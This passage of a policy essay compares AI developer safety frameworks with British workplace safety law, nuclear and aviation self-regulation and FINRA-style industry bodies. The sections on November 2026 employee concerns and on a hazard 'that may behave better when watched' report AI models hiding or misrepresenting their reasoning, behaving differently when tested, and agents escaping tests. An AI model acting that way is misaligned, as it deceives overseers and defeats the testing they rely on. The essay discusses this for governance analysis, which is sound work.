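The Robens committee thought safety was "not a management prerogative" and wanted workers to help make and monitor safety arrangements. But it rejected compulsory safety representatives and committees as "rather too rigid" and too narrow. Ashton explains that it preferred a general duty to consult, similar to one nationalised industries already had, with a code of practice describing model arrangements. This would let a steelworks and a small workshop consult in different ways.

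The committee was also impressed that joint safety committees already covered nearly 70 per cent of workers in factories with more than 50 employees. Sirrs thinks the committee accepted the employers' argument that compulsion would undermine these voluntary efforts. The argument was weak, because many firms had set up their joint committees only after ministers threatened to legislate.

The unions wanted the Act itself to spell out employers' duties, and wanted the new rights to go only to recognised unions, meaning those with which an employer negotiates. Jenny Bacon, who later ran the Health and Safety Executive, recalled that they ran short of time and accepted a general duty as better than nothing. They got much of what they wanted three years later. *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, in force from October 1978, let recognised unions appoint representatives,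 who may:

- inspect the workplace every three months, and again after a serious accident or a substantial change in conditions
- investigate hazards and complaints, and talk to employees in private
- copy the safety documents that the law requires the employer to keep
- speak to government inspectors on the workers' behalf
- take paid time off for these duties and for training

Any two representatives can require the employer to set up a safety committee within three months. The employer must give representatives the information they need. It may withhold information if disclosure would seriously harm the business, unless the harm would come only from what the information reveals about safety. Representatives cannot order dangerous work to stop.

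*How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?* (Barrett and James, 1981) suggests that these rules owed more to the government's wish to extend collective bargaining than to Robens's hope of involving the whole workforce. Workers whose employers recognised no union had to wait until 1996 for separate consultation rules. The TUC says that union-backed representatives are more effective because they can draw on their union's advice. It has an interest in saying so, but a representative who has to challenge their employer alone is probably in a weaker position.

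### Seats for employers, unions and, partly, the public

Unions also helped make national policy, holding three seats on the Health and Safety Commission, the same number as employers. Myers adds that the local-government member represented both the public and the councils that inspected shops and offices. This gave people living near a chemical works little representation. Below the Commission, employers and unions sat on advisory committees that discussed particular industries and hazards, including nuclear installations and dangerous pathogens.

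Myers thinks the main employers' and union organisations represent their own sides less well than they did in the 1970s. About half of British employees belonged to a union at the end of that decade, compared with under a quarter now. When the Commission merged with the Executive in 2009, the commissioners became non-executive directors, who have a smaller role in making policy than commissioners did.

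Tombs and Whyte think the decline of the unions is dangerous because the Robens system relied on them to press employers from inside the workplace. They note that fatal and major injury rates rose by 31 per cent in manufacturing and 45 per cent in construction between 1981 and 1985, during and after a deep recession. Unions were stronger then than in 2010, when they predicted that another recession would bring more deaths and injuries. The Health and Safety Executive recorded 147 worker deaths in 2009/10, more than 170 the following year, and 136 in 2013/14. Such a brief rise only weakly supports the prediction, but a recession also reduces the number of people doing dangerous work, which can hide an increase in the risk to each of them.

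Alan Dalton, a safety coordinator for the Transport and General Workers' Union, made almost the opposite complaint. In *Consensus Kills* (2000), he blamed the partnership between unions, employers and the state for muting workers' voices. According to *A Tribute to Alan Dalton*, published by the anti-asbestos campaign IBAS, he believed that people joined unions so that someone would stand up for their safety, but that unions were compromising everywhere from government committees to the shop floor.

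Dalton had a point, because a union official who has helped negotiate a weak standard will find it awkward to campaign against it. But a union that gave up its seats would lose early warning of new policies and the chance to improve them. A seat is probably most useful to an organisation that can also apply pressure outside the meeting.

### Do workers' representatives prevent injuries?

Most studies of unions and workplace injuries, in several industries and countries, have found no clear benefit. Some studies of American coal mines in the 1970s found more injuries at union mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, re-examined the question with better data on 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, comparing union and non-union mines after allowing for differences such as size, age and productivity.

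| Outcome | Rate in union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% lower |
| Traumatic injuries, such as amputations and fractures | 24% lower |
| Other reported injuries | 35% higher |
| All reported injuries | 15% higher |

Miners probably report more of their minor injuries when a union protects them from retaliation, since it is hard to see why a union would prevent crushed hands but cause sprained backs. Deaths and amputations are hard to hide, so Morantz trusts those figures more. An inspector who looked only at total injuries would have concluded that the union mines were more dangerous. An AI developer whose staff can safely report problems may likewise disclose more incidents than a secretive competitor.

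The reduction in deaths in union mines could be anywhere from 29 to 83 per cent, and Morantz could not check whether union miners were more experienced. In the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, deaths were still much lower with a union, but the difference in traumatic injuries shrank to about 10 per cent and could have been due to chance. She thinks these mines were too unusual to support much of a conclusion about the rest.

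The benefit was greatest in large mines, and for traumatic injuries it became clear only after 1998. Morantz's preferred explanation is that the miners' union needed many years to train people who could use their rights well. The union's safety committees also had more power than British representatives, because the union's contract with the mine operators let them shut down a dangerous section. Her study is good evidence that well-trained representatives with real power improve safety, but not that consultation alone does.

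### How much power do AI developers' employees have?

Staff at AI developers know more about the models than almost anyone else, and they are hard to replace because their skills are scarce. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse.

OpenAI's employees showed even greater power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned within days. But the directors governed a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than investors, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale. Whether or not the board was right, the employees were not acting as representatives of the public.

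Shares give employees some of the company's reasons to accept risk. In the worked example of a $10bn release, an employee who thought only about the value of their shares would accept a 2 per cent chance of disaster, while the break-even risk for everyone else was 0.44 per cent. Employees also care about other things, and some have given up a lot of money for their principles. But they are a tiny part of the population at risk. If frontier developers employed 100,000 people in total, that would be about one in 80,000 people worldwide.

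### Warning the public

Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2m of his shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks they feared did not involve any. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and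 independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report concerns to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who go to newspapers. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the high threshold for safety warnings, which must concern a risk that meets the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53, including by failing to follow its own framework. This protection may be more useful, because an employee doesn't have to predict a catastrophe to show that the company skipped a promised test.

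These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who found a serious problem might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. British law is broader in this respect. Since 1999 it has protected workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

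Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bring American law closer to this by protecting people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but also covered contractors. Both measures were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They thought it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government about the agent before it reached Hugging Face's systems.

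Even a good law may be hard to use. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may keep quiet in case she was dismissed for objecting.

Whistleblower laws also protect people only after they have learned of a problem. British safety representatives can look for problems, and they have paid time and a right to documents to help them do it. AI employees could elect representatives with similar rights to see test results, question managers and talk to regulators. The British exception for business secrets would need careful wording, because a developer could use it to withhold almost anything about how its models work.

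### What employees said in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote out a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, but others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew about the models said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

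The report is a serious warning, but it doesn't show how many employees hold these views. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. Elected representatives could have surveyed everyone and published the result. The people Mills spoke to also disagreed about what to do, so the employees don't share one position.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. Anthropic's pause in general releases became public six days later. There is no good evidence that the employees' concerns caused the pause, though managers who depend on scarce staff had good reason to listen to them.

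Some people in the companies want to keep the most powerful models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but customers and independent researchers could no longer discover faults in the models by using them. Employees, and any evaluators the companies let in, would then be almost the only people able to raise the alarm.

### Who could represent the public?

The public has no formal role when a developer writes or changes its framework. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer answer to a board and a trust that the public does not elect. Even in California, a developer need not tell the public about a change until after making it. By contrast, the Health and Safety Commission had to consult before it proposed regulations, including those of 1977.

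**Legislatures** have the best claim to speak for the public, because voters can remove their members and their laws bind every company. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills on regulating or promoting AI. But a legislature cannot review every new version of a framework when one company alone has issued nine in three years. Congress can also override the state legislatures that acted first. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI development. Most of the people exposed to an American model also cannot vote in American elections.

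**Elected boards** could follow the work more closely. German employees elect half the supervisory board of companies with more than 2,000 workers, but employees of AI companies are a poor substitute for the public. Voters could instead elect the members of a regulator, as they do for electricity in some American states. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that households paid less for electricity in those states, which suggests that elected regulators pay attention to voters. However, voters see an electricity bill every month, whereas they might not notice that a regulator was neglecting the risk of a rare catastrophe until it happened.

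**Civil society groups** can read a framework closely and complain quickly, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. But unlike unions, most have no large membership that chose them, and they depend on donors. They also have no right to see what the company has withheld. British consumer law offers a way to give such groups more influence without assuming that they speak for everyone. Approved consumer organisations can make a "super-complaint" about a market, and the competition regulator must publish a response within 90 days. An AI regulator could have the same duty when a recognised group objects to a change in a framework.

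**Public consultation** would be the easiest to introduce. A developer could publish a proposed change to its framework, wait 60 days and answer the main objections before the change took effect, with an exception for urgent safety measures. Companies and well-funded groups would probably write most of the responses, and the developer could ignore them all unless a regulator had to approve the change. Still, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it would have had to defend that decision.

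A panel of randomly chosen citizens would be harder for organised interests to dominate. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. That exercise was about how a model should behave, but a panel could also consider how large a risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster medical progress. Its members would need experts to estimate the risk, but could decide without engineering training how much of it they were willing to bear.

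## Where does the comparison with workplace safety fail?

A panel of citizens could decide how much risk to accept only if they knew how large the risk was. In 1970, officials could start to estimate the risk of factory work by counting deaths. They cannot do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Factories and AI developers differ in several other ways, and most of the differences strengthen the critics' objections to self-regulation, but some also weaken the remedies the critics wanted.

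### No record to learn from

British factory inspectors saw enough accidents to tell what helped. For example, accidents at power presses fell sharply after 1965. There have been no AI catastrophes so far, so counting them cannot show whether a safety framework works.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high a risk could be when no failure has yet occurred. After n trials without a failure, the risk per trial could still be as high as about 3 divided by n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 releases without a disaster, the risk could be up to about 3 per cent per release.

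The rule assumes that every release carries the same risk, p, and that the outcome of one does not affect the others. The chance that n releases all go well is then (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because any higher risk would make n good releases even less likely. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small risks, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

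| Releases without a disaster | Highest plausible risk per release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the earlier worked example, society broke even at a risk of 0.6 per cent and the company at 2 per cent. A hundred releases without a disaster could not show that the risk was below either figure. If each release carried a 1 per cent risk, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no disaster in all 100, and most people would probably feel quite safe after such a run.

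An upper limit on risk calculated from a clean record of past releases is too low, because the calculation assumes that releases are similar and independent. Each new model can usually do more than the last, and developers use many of the same methods, so their models could share a flaw. But an upper limit doesn't rule out a much lower risk, so someone with other good reasons to think the risk is tiny can still think so.

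The lack of a record strengthens the objection that a company can neglect safety without anyone noticing. BP's injury figures at Texas City looked good until the refinery exploded, and AI developers lack even comparable figures for the risks in their frameworks. The lack of a record also makes the critics' case harder to prove, because nobody can compare catastrophe rates at inspected and uninspected developers. Researchers can count lesser events, such as agents escaping from tests, but they don't know how many such events to expect for each catastrophe.

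### Harm that nobody can undo

British safety law grew largely by reacting to disasters. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) gives the example of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, where a pumping engine's beam broke in 1862 and blocked the only shaft. The accident suffocated 204 miners, and two years later a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Other mines could still apply the lesson from Hartley, but a bad enough AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it.

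Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that irreversible harm calls for rules that apply before a model's release, because a court can act only after the damage. This weakens the case for the compliance approach. An inspector could reasonably give a factory three weeks to fence a machine, since in that time the machine would probably hurt nobody and be unlikely to hurt more than one or two people. A regulator has less reason to be patient with a developer whose safeguards against biological weapons do not work.

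Some of the dangers that the frameworks cover are reversible. Companies recover from most cyberattacks, and a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, though not copies that people have already downloaded or stolen.

### What is reasonably practicable when nobody knows what works?

A court deciding whether a machine guard was reasonably practicable can find out what guards cost, how often such machines injure people and what other firms do. In AI, it would have much less settled practice to go by. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness standards, and that models change too quickly for testing to keep up easily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's regulatory proposal for being far more specific about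 overriding other laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would assess models.

Suppose a safeguard would delay a model at a cost of $1bn, and the disaster it guards against would cost $5tn. If the safeguard cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it is worth $50bn and the law would clearly require it. If it cuts the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, it is worth $50m. The delay would cost 20 times the expected harm it prevents, which a court might well call grossly disproportionate. Experts could easily disagree by this much about how far a new safeguard reduces the risk.

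Uncertainty about the size of the risk supports both Robens's view that officials should not write detailed rules too early and the TUC's complaint that general duties are hard to enforce. If the developer bore the burden of proof, it would lose any case in which neither side could establish the size of the risk. But if developers always lost, the duty would amount to a ban. A government that wanted to allow some models would still have to say what evidence it would accept.

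### A dozen firms, not all in one country

A shortage of inspectors, an old complaint about workplace safety regulation, would be much easier to fix in AI because there are few frontier developers. But even a few companies can overpower a regulator. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had their own government supervisory office. Fannie Mae found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives, paid for favourable research and persuaded officials to have critical reports rewritten. Both companies took excessive risks and share much of the blame for the 2008 financial crisis. AI developers are also rich and politically important, so their regulator would need protection from their influence as well as enough staff.

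Foreign competition is a harder problem for AI than it was for factories. A careless foreign factory could undercut a British one without injuring British workers, but a careless foreign AI developer could both take a cautious company's customers and harm people in that company's country. This makes the race between developers worse. It also limits what inspection, the critics' usual remedy, can achieve, because inspectors have no powers abroad. But this is not a good argument for voluntary frameworks, since foreign rivals do not have to follow those either.

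### A hazard that may behave better when watched

A power press works the same way whether or not an inspector is in the room, but, as Rost noted, recent AI models can behave differently when they detect a test. If a model does this, a thousand tests in which it behaves well are weak evidence of how it will behave in use, and the rule of three no longer gives a reliable upper limit on its failure rate.

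Workplace inspectors have faced this problem with managers, though not with machines. A manager who expects a visit can tidy the workshop and put the safety guards back on the machines, so inspectors arrive unannounced and talk to workers in private. AI developers can similarly make tests look like ordinary use and monitor models after release, but disguising tests may get harder as models get better at recognising them. A model that can mislead its developer can also mislead a government inspector, so the problem justifies more caution whoever does the checking.

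### Supervised self-regulation

The Robens committee designed its system mainly for ordinary accidents, so it may be the wrong part of British safety law to compare with AI. Britain developed a stricter system for major hazards after June 1974, when a badly designed modification failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

The government's Advisory Committee on Major Hazards considered licensing dangerous plants but thought heavy-handed licensing moved responsibility from the operator to the state and discouraged innovation. In 1979 it recommended "supervised self-regulation" instead. Under regulations that put this into practice in 1984, a manufacturer using certain dangerous substances had to send the Health and Safety Executive a safety case, a document showing that it had identified its major hazards and had them under control. The manufacturer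 still chose its own precautions. The Executive did not formally approve the document, but it could demand improvements until it was satisfied with the information.

Company safety frameworks resemble this arrangement without most of the supervision, since no American regulator can send one back as inadequate.

### What Piper Alpha changed

Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and his report went further than supervised self-regulation. Under the regulations that followed in 1992, the regulator had to accept an offshore operator's safety case before the operator could lawfully run the installation. The case had to show three things:

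- that the operator's management system would keep it within the law
- that it had adequate arrangements for audits
- that it had identified every major hazard and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable

An operator that failed to follow the procedures in its own safety case could be prosecuted. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". It is very close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. California's law includes only half of their model.

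The offshore system also kept some detailed rules. After Piper Alpha, platforms had to have emergency shutdown valves in specified places, regardless of the operator's own assessment. Cullen thought that most regulations should set goals, but that the state should dictate the method when only one was adequate.

He also gave a reason not to rely on licensing alone. After the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965, an official report found that the government's only way to enforce safety procedures was to revoke the operator's licence. That is too drastic for most breaches. A government that could block an AI model but do nothing milder would have the same problem.

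### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case for each major decision about a model. A framework covers all of a company's models, whereas a safety case is an argument that one model is safe enough for one kind of use. The model is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer must explain why following its framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that it followed the framework. Safety cases of this kind could make a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk easier to challenge.

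Under one illustrative threshold, a model is acceptable if the chance of its causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million a year. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience would take about 30 million years without such an event. The developer therefore has to argue from what the model can do and how its safeguards work.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI can no longer use this argument for Astra's hacking abilities, because it has rated them Critical. It would instead have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

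Even in older industries, the evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin, although most practitioners think they do. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe.

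Safety engineers call this sort of document "paper safety". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) worry that AI safety cases could become paper safety too because they concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. The three argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it passed a final test. An AI developer could similarly record how it chose its training methods and what it did to keep knowledge of weapons out of the model.

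This is good advice, but following it will not make AI as predictable as an engine. Engineers choose an engine's parts and can calculate the load at which each will fail, whereas AI developers choose how to train a model and have to find out afterwards how it behaves.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Nuclear power and aviation offer more encouraging examples of what companies can do together. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from each industry and concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important part in AI safety, citing companies' expertise and resources. It makes recommendations to national regulators as well as to industry groups. The voluntary schemes in both industries worked alongside powerful regulators.

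After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants using teams that include staff from other operators. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that INPO borrowed more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The inspectors compare each plant with standards that are often higher than the law requires, then give the operator a written report and a numerical score. If an operator does not respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the operator's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board.

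INPO's last resort is to suspend an operator's membership, which it had never done by 2007. Suspension would make it difficult for the operator to get insurance, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers only INPO members. The insurer also uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums, so an unsafe operator pays more before it has an accident. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had nothing comparable in its first decade.

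INPO also has a large regulator behind it, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke an operator's licence. The NRC had about 4,000 employees in 2012, more than ten times as many as INPO had in 2007. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that the operator has not reported, it must make sure that the NRC is told. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, mentions a case in which INPO got two senior executives of a plant owner removed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

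INPO's own figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. The improvement may not all be due to INPO, because output had been rising before INPO existed and the NRC also tightened its regulation after Three Mile Island.

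INPO had an easier job than an AI equivalent would, because safety was profitable for its members. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m. An AI developer that blocks dangerous requests may annoy its customers and earn nothing extra.

### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

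In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO lists what it thinks makes self-regulation work. Taylor and Wolak add two economic conditions, a shared danger and limited profits from taking risks. AI developers meet few of these conditions fully:

| What helped in nuclear power | Do AI developers have it? |
|---|---|
| Chief executives take part personally | To some extent; several leaders have publicly called for joint limits or laws |
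| The industry agrees on demanding standards | No; each company writes its own framework |
| Rivals' staff inspect each site | No; METR works inside two developers, but it is not a rival |
| The inspecting body judges its members independently | No industry body yet does this |
| Inspection results affect insurance | No |
| Members can speak frankly because reports are confidential | Partly, through agreements with evaluators |
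| A regulator can shut down a dangerous operator | The EU can restrict a model, but American states cannot block one on safety grounds |
| One company's accident would hurt all the others | Probably, but less than in nuclear power |
| Taking risks brings little extra profit | No |

The last two conditions probably matter most. After Three Mile Island, a utility executive said that each operator was "a hostage of every other". The public could get its electricity from other sources, so one more accident might have closed every nuclear plant in the country. Regulators also limited what operators could charge, so a reckless operator had little to gain. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where firms could make large profits by taking risks and expected to survive a scandal because the economy needed them.

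AI developers seem more like the banks in this respect. A company that releases a powerful model first can earn a fortune. A disaster might turn the public against the whole industry, but governments and businesses that depend on AI would find it hard to give up. Trout nevertheless thinks that developers have a common reputation to protect, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could be the beginning of an INPO for AI, though it has "a very long way to go".

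Trout would speed this up by requiring developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer they own together. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but the nuclear example gives it some support. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20bn, which is 0.4 per cent of the $5tn disaster in the worked example. The insurance would be useful mainly because it would give rivals a financial reason to inspect each other.

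The arrival of new companies is testing the nuclear industry's system of self-regulation. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and many had only designs on paper. The NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture as one reason for planning fewer inspections. Tombs and Whyte would see this as the beginning of regulatory degradation, because the regulator is stepping back just as companies that never experienced Three Mile Island are entering the industry.

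INPO offers a useful precedent for dealing with foreign companies. Through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, it belongs to the same regional centre as operators from China, Romania, South Africa and elsewhere, and they take part in each other's reviews. Unlike these operators, American and Chinese AI developers often compete for the same customers, and their governments also regard the technology as a military advantage.

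### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a good system for learning from events that hurt nobody. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to a program that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

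Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* describes how safety scientists search such reports to find problems before they cause a crash. It puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than one in 98 million. Airlines make enough flights for researchers to estimate such a small risk from experience, but AI developers cannot estimate such small risks this way.

For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends keeping operators, regulators and accident investigators separate, because operators otherwise tend to hide incidents and regulators to politicise them. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise both the airline and the regulator. California's investigation of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, ended in a lawsuit, which gave the company good reason to disclose as little as possible.

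*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, calls for a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the aviation system. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only about a dozen companies, and perhaps only one small team, could have written a detailed report about an unreleased model. Companies might also report only the incidents that make them look responsible. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI thinks voluntary reports from AI companies are insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate serious incidents.

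Aviation combines voluntary reporting with strict law. Pilots may choose whether to report a mistake, but the law requires airlines to fly certified aircraft. Aviation's record is therefore a good argument for letting employees of AI companies report problems without punishment, but a poor one for leaving safety standards to the companies.

### An industry body under government supervision

Thomas would give the AI industry a body that writes binding rules, like the one American finance has had for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) governs more than 3,000 firms that trade securities. These firms must join and fund it, and it can fine them or ban them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the Commission can reverse them within 60 days.

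For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large developer to join the new body, which could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. Each developer would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. If a model exceeded a threshold for biological risk, for example, the developer would have to complete further tests before release. The body could suspend the model if the developer skipped them, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing.

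This would remedy several faults of voluntary frameworks. Companies could not avoid the rules by leaving, and they could agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law. Engineers who understood the models would help write the rules, and officials could reject weak ones. Robens had hoped that industry would write many of the codes of practice for workplace safety, but Cullen noted in 1996 that the Health and Safety Commission had produced almost all the approved codes. With compulsory membership and fees, an industry body might produce more.

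Finance is still a slightly odd model for preventing catastrophes, because much of FINRA's work concerns brokers who mistreat customers, which happens often enough for the regulator to learn from experience. Members of self-regulatory bodies have also colluded. In 1994, researchers found that Nasdaq dealers avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide at their customers' expense.

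Thomas accepts that a body with only about a dozen powerful members would need strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. Developers with seats on the body might also go easy on a rival because they expected the same treatment later, or vote to suspend its model because they wanted its customers. Nuclear operators seldom had the second motive, because they rarely competed with each other. A supervising agency for AI would therefore have to check for decisions that were too harsh as well as too lenient.
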